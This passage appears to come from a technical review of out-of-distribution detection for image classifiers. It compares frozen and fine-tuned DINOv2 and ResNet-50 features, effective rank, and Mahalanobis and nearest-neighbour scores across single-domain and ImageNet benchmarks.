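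The experiments used eleven single-domain datasets. Held-out classes, about a third of those in each dataset, supplied the in-domain OOD images, and other datasets supplied the out-of-domain images. The table gives average FPR95 for ten of the eleven datasets.

| Network | Score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
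| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 made it better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting other domains. Yang and colleagues cite the fine-tuned ResNet's 38.9% error rate as evidence that fine-tuning causes domain information to collapse. But the Mahalanobis score lowers that rate to 16.2% on the same network, so much of the information was still there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure mutual information directly, and that detection can be poor even when the features contain plenty of domain information.

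The harm also varied greatly between datasets, and training on a single domain did not always worsen out-of-domain detection. Yang and colleagues (2026) used the Mahalanobis score on DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on food photographs raised FPR95 for other domains from 0.7% to 37.3%, while fine-tuning on colon tissue lowered it from 0.35% to 0.06%.

Frozen DINOv2 had the opposite weakness, failing on new classes of colon tissue, where its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 100%. Yang and colleagues conclude that its features contain no information about tissue type, which is too strong, because their 2025 paper reports a still poor but lower FPR95 of 67.4% for the same frozen encoder with nearest neighbours. The features may separate tissue types in directions that contribute little to either score.

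Because each network does better where the other fails, the 2025 paper combines them. A *domain filter* first rejects any image whose nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 features exceeds the 99th percentile of the training images' distances. A detector on the fine-tuned network then scores the rest. With a ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours in the second stage, FPR95 fell from 25.8% to 2.5% for other domains and stayed at about 64% for new classes. The filter worked less well when the training set was photographs of rocks, because a few odd images, such as one of a marble countertop, raised the threshold so far that FPR95 for other domains was still 52.5%.

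### Measuring rank and detection in the same networks

The 2026 paper measures effective rank as well as detection, so it tests more directly whether collapse causes detectors to fail. Yang and colleagues argue that supervised training on one domain squeezes the features into the few directions that separate the classes. In ResNet-50s trained on six of eight datasets, the effective rank, computed from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, was close to the number of classes.

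If low rank were the main cause of failure, networks with a higher rank should be better at detecting inputs from other domains. The next table combines these ranks with the FPR95 for other domains from the 2025 paper, whose ResNet-50s were trained in the same way.

| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 13.2% | 12.5% |
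| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 62.7% | 52.1% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 61.8% | 44.2% |

The two networks with the highest rank were the worst at detecting images from other domains. This does not show that high rank is harmful, because the datasets differ in many ways. Photographs of food and rocks are more varied than microscope images, so they have more in common with ordinary photographs, and the rock dataset has only about 1,500 training images. But rank is a poor guide to how well networks trained on different data detect unfamiliar inputs.

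Yang and colleagues also prove that distance scores fail when both training and OOD features have almost no component outside the class directions. Their measurements only partly support this assumption. In 38 of 40 training runs, the OOD features had a larger average component outside those directions than the training features did. A Mahalanobis score can amplify this difference, and on average it detected other domains better than nearest neighbours did, with an FPR95 of 25.6% compared with 35.0%.

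They then tried to restore the lost information with *teacher-guided training*. For each training image, they took the features of a frozen DINOv2 and removed the directions that separate the class averages. While the new network learned to classify, a small extra head learned to predict what remained of the DINOv2 features. After training, they discarded the head and DINOv2.

This raised the average effective rank from 60 to 84. With the Mahalanobis score, average FPR95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. For satellite images, the rank roughly doubled and FPR95 for other domains fell from 13.7% to 1.8%. But the extra head also gives the network information from DINOv2, which was trained on a large and varied collection of images. The higher rank could be a side effect of that information rather than the reason for better detection.

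Ray's experiment avoids this problem by changing only how compact the classes are. *Centre loss* penalises the distance between each image's features and the average features of its class. Adding it to a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937, averaged over house numbers, selected CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. This drop is consistent with the idea that squeezing classes together removes useful variation, but the evidence is weak because Ray trained the classifier without centre loss only once, and five runs with it ranged from 0.921 to 0.945.

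Using features from two layers instead of one raised AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937, again in a single run. The gain was larger for house numbers than for CIFAR-100 classes, as expected if earlier layers keep more texture and colour. Both comparisons used a final detector that combined the Mahalanobis score with other signals and had trained on some house-number images, so neither tests distance in feature space alone.

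### Frozen encoders on ImageNet

Several large pretrained encoders can detect OOD images without fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six vision transformers of similar size: DINO, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and three networks that match images with text. ImageNet was the in-distribution set, and the OOD images showed plants and animals, scenes, and textures.

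DINOv2 was the best by a large margin. With nearest-neighbour detection, its average FPR95 was 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, which was trained on images and text. On two harder OOD sets with images close to the ImageNet classes, the figures were 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on matching images with captions does little to make a network keep fine detail. DINOv2 learns partly by predicting the features of hidden patches, which may preserve more of it.

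The masked autoencoder was evaluated only with a nearest-neighbour test. This test may underestimate its features if they hold useful information in directions with little variance, as the earlier fine-tuning results suggested.

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet labels made detection worse on three of the four main OOD sets, so labels can harm detection even on a dataset far more varied than a single-domain one. But the damage depended on the fine-tuning method. Zhao and colleagues divided the ImageNet classes into groups, gave each group its own copy of the network's last block, and trained on mixtures of images. This lowered average FPR95 from 29.3% to 17.0%.

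Even with large encoders, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection still depends on choosing which feature directions to use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested 12 models with ImageNet as the in-distribution set. For each model, it computed the principal components of the combined in-distribution and OOD features, then kept the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This consistently beat the best ordinary detector by a wide margin.

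A real detector could not do this, because it would need the OOD images in advance. But the result shows that the features contained usable information, which ordinary scores obscured by including irrelevant directions. Raising the effective rank would not necessarily help, since the added directions could also be irrelevant.

### Separating the objective from everything else

DINOv2 trained on a much larger image collection than DINO or the masked autoencoder, so its advantage does not come from its objective alone. Scale cannot fully explain the advantage either, because the image-text networks also trained on very large collections and did worse. The content of the data, the objective and the choice of score could all contribute.

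A large pretraining collection may also include images like those in the OOD sets. DINOv2 could then recognise them even though they are absent from the dataset that defines what counts as in-distribution. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether frozen DINOv2 features could separate chest X-rays from colon tissue, on the assumption that DINOv2 had seen neither. The features gave an FPR95 of 0.1%, which they contrast with 41.0% for ReAct, a detector that clips large activations in the fine-tuned ResNet. But simple class probabilities from the same ResNet gave 3.3%, so this pair was easy to separate. The test makes it less likely that overlap between the pretraining and OOD images fully explains DINOv2's results, but it does not measure how much overlap helps on ordinary photographs.

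*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so the networks shared an architecture and training images. Their training methods differed, and included different augmentations, adversarial training, and contrastive pretraining followed by supervised training of the final classifier. The paper tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD sets.

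The type of OOD set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector explained by itself. This means that a detector could work well with one network and badly with another. Without the near OOD sets, on which all detectors struggled, the interaction explained 33%.

Detection AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Some methods that raise accuracy further, such as training on blended images, compressed the features and made the outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. Performance fell most for detectors based on class probabilities or particular activation patterns, and was more stable for those based on distances or feature statistics.

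Class probabilities also distinguish poorly between unfamiliar images and difficult familiar ones. The class-probability score had an AUROC of 0.91 when the in-distribution images were ones the network had classified correctly, but only 0.68 when they were ones it had misclassified. The nearest-neighbour score fell less, from 0.89 to 0.84.

The single-domain experiments lack a similar control. Frozen DINOv2 and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 differ in objective, architecture and pretraining data, and only the ResNet-50 was trained further on the target domain. Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning isolates the effect of that training, which accounts for a large part of the gap. Testing a frozen ResNet-50 with its original ImageNet weights would show how well supervised features detect other domains before fine-tuning narrows them. If it did nearly as well as frozen DINOv2, the advantage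 would come mainly from varied pretraining data and frozen weights, and much less from training without labels.
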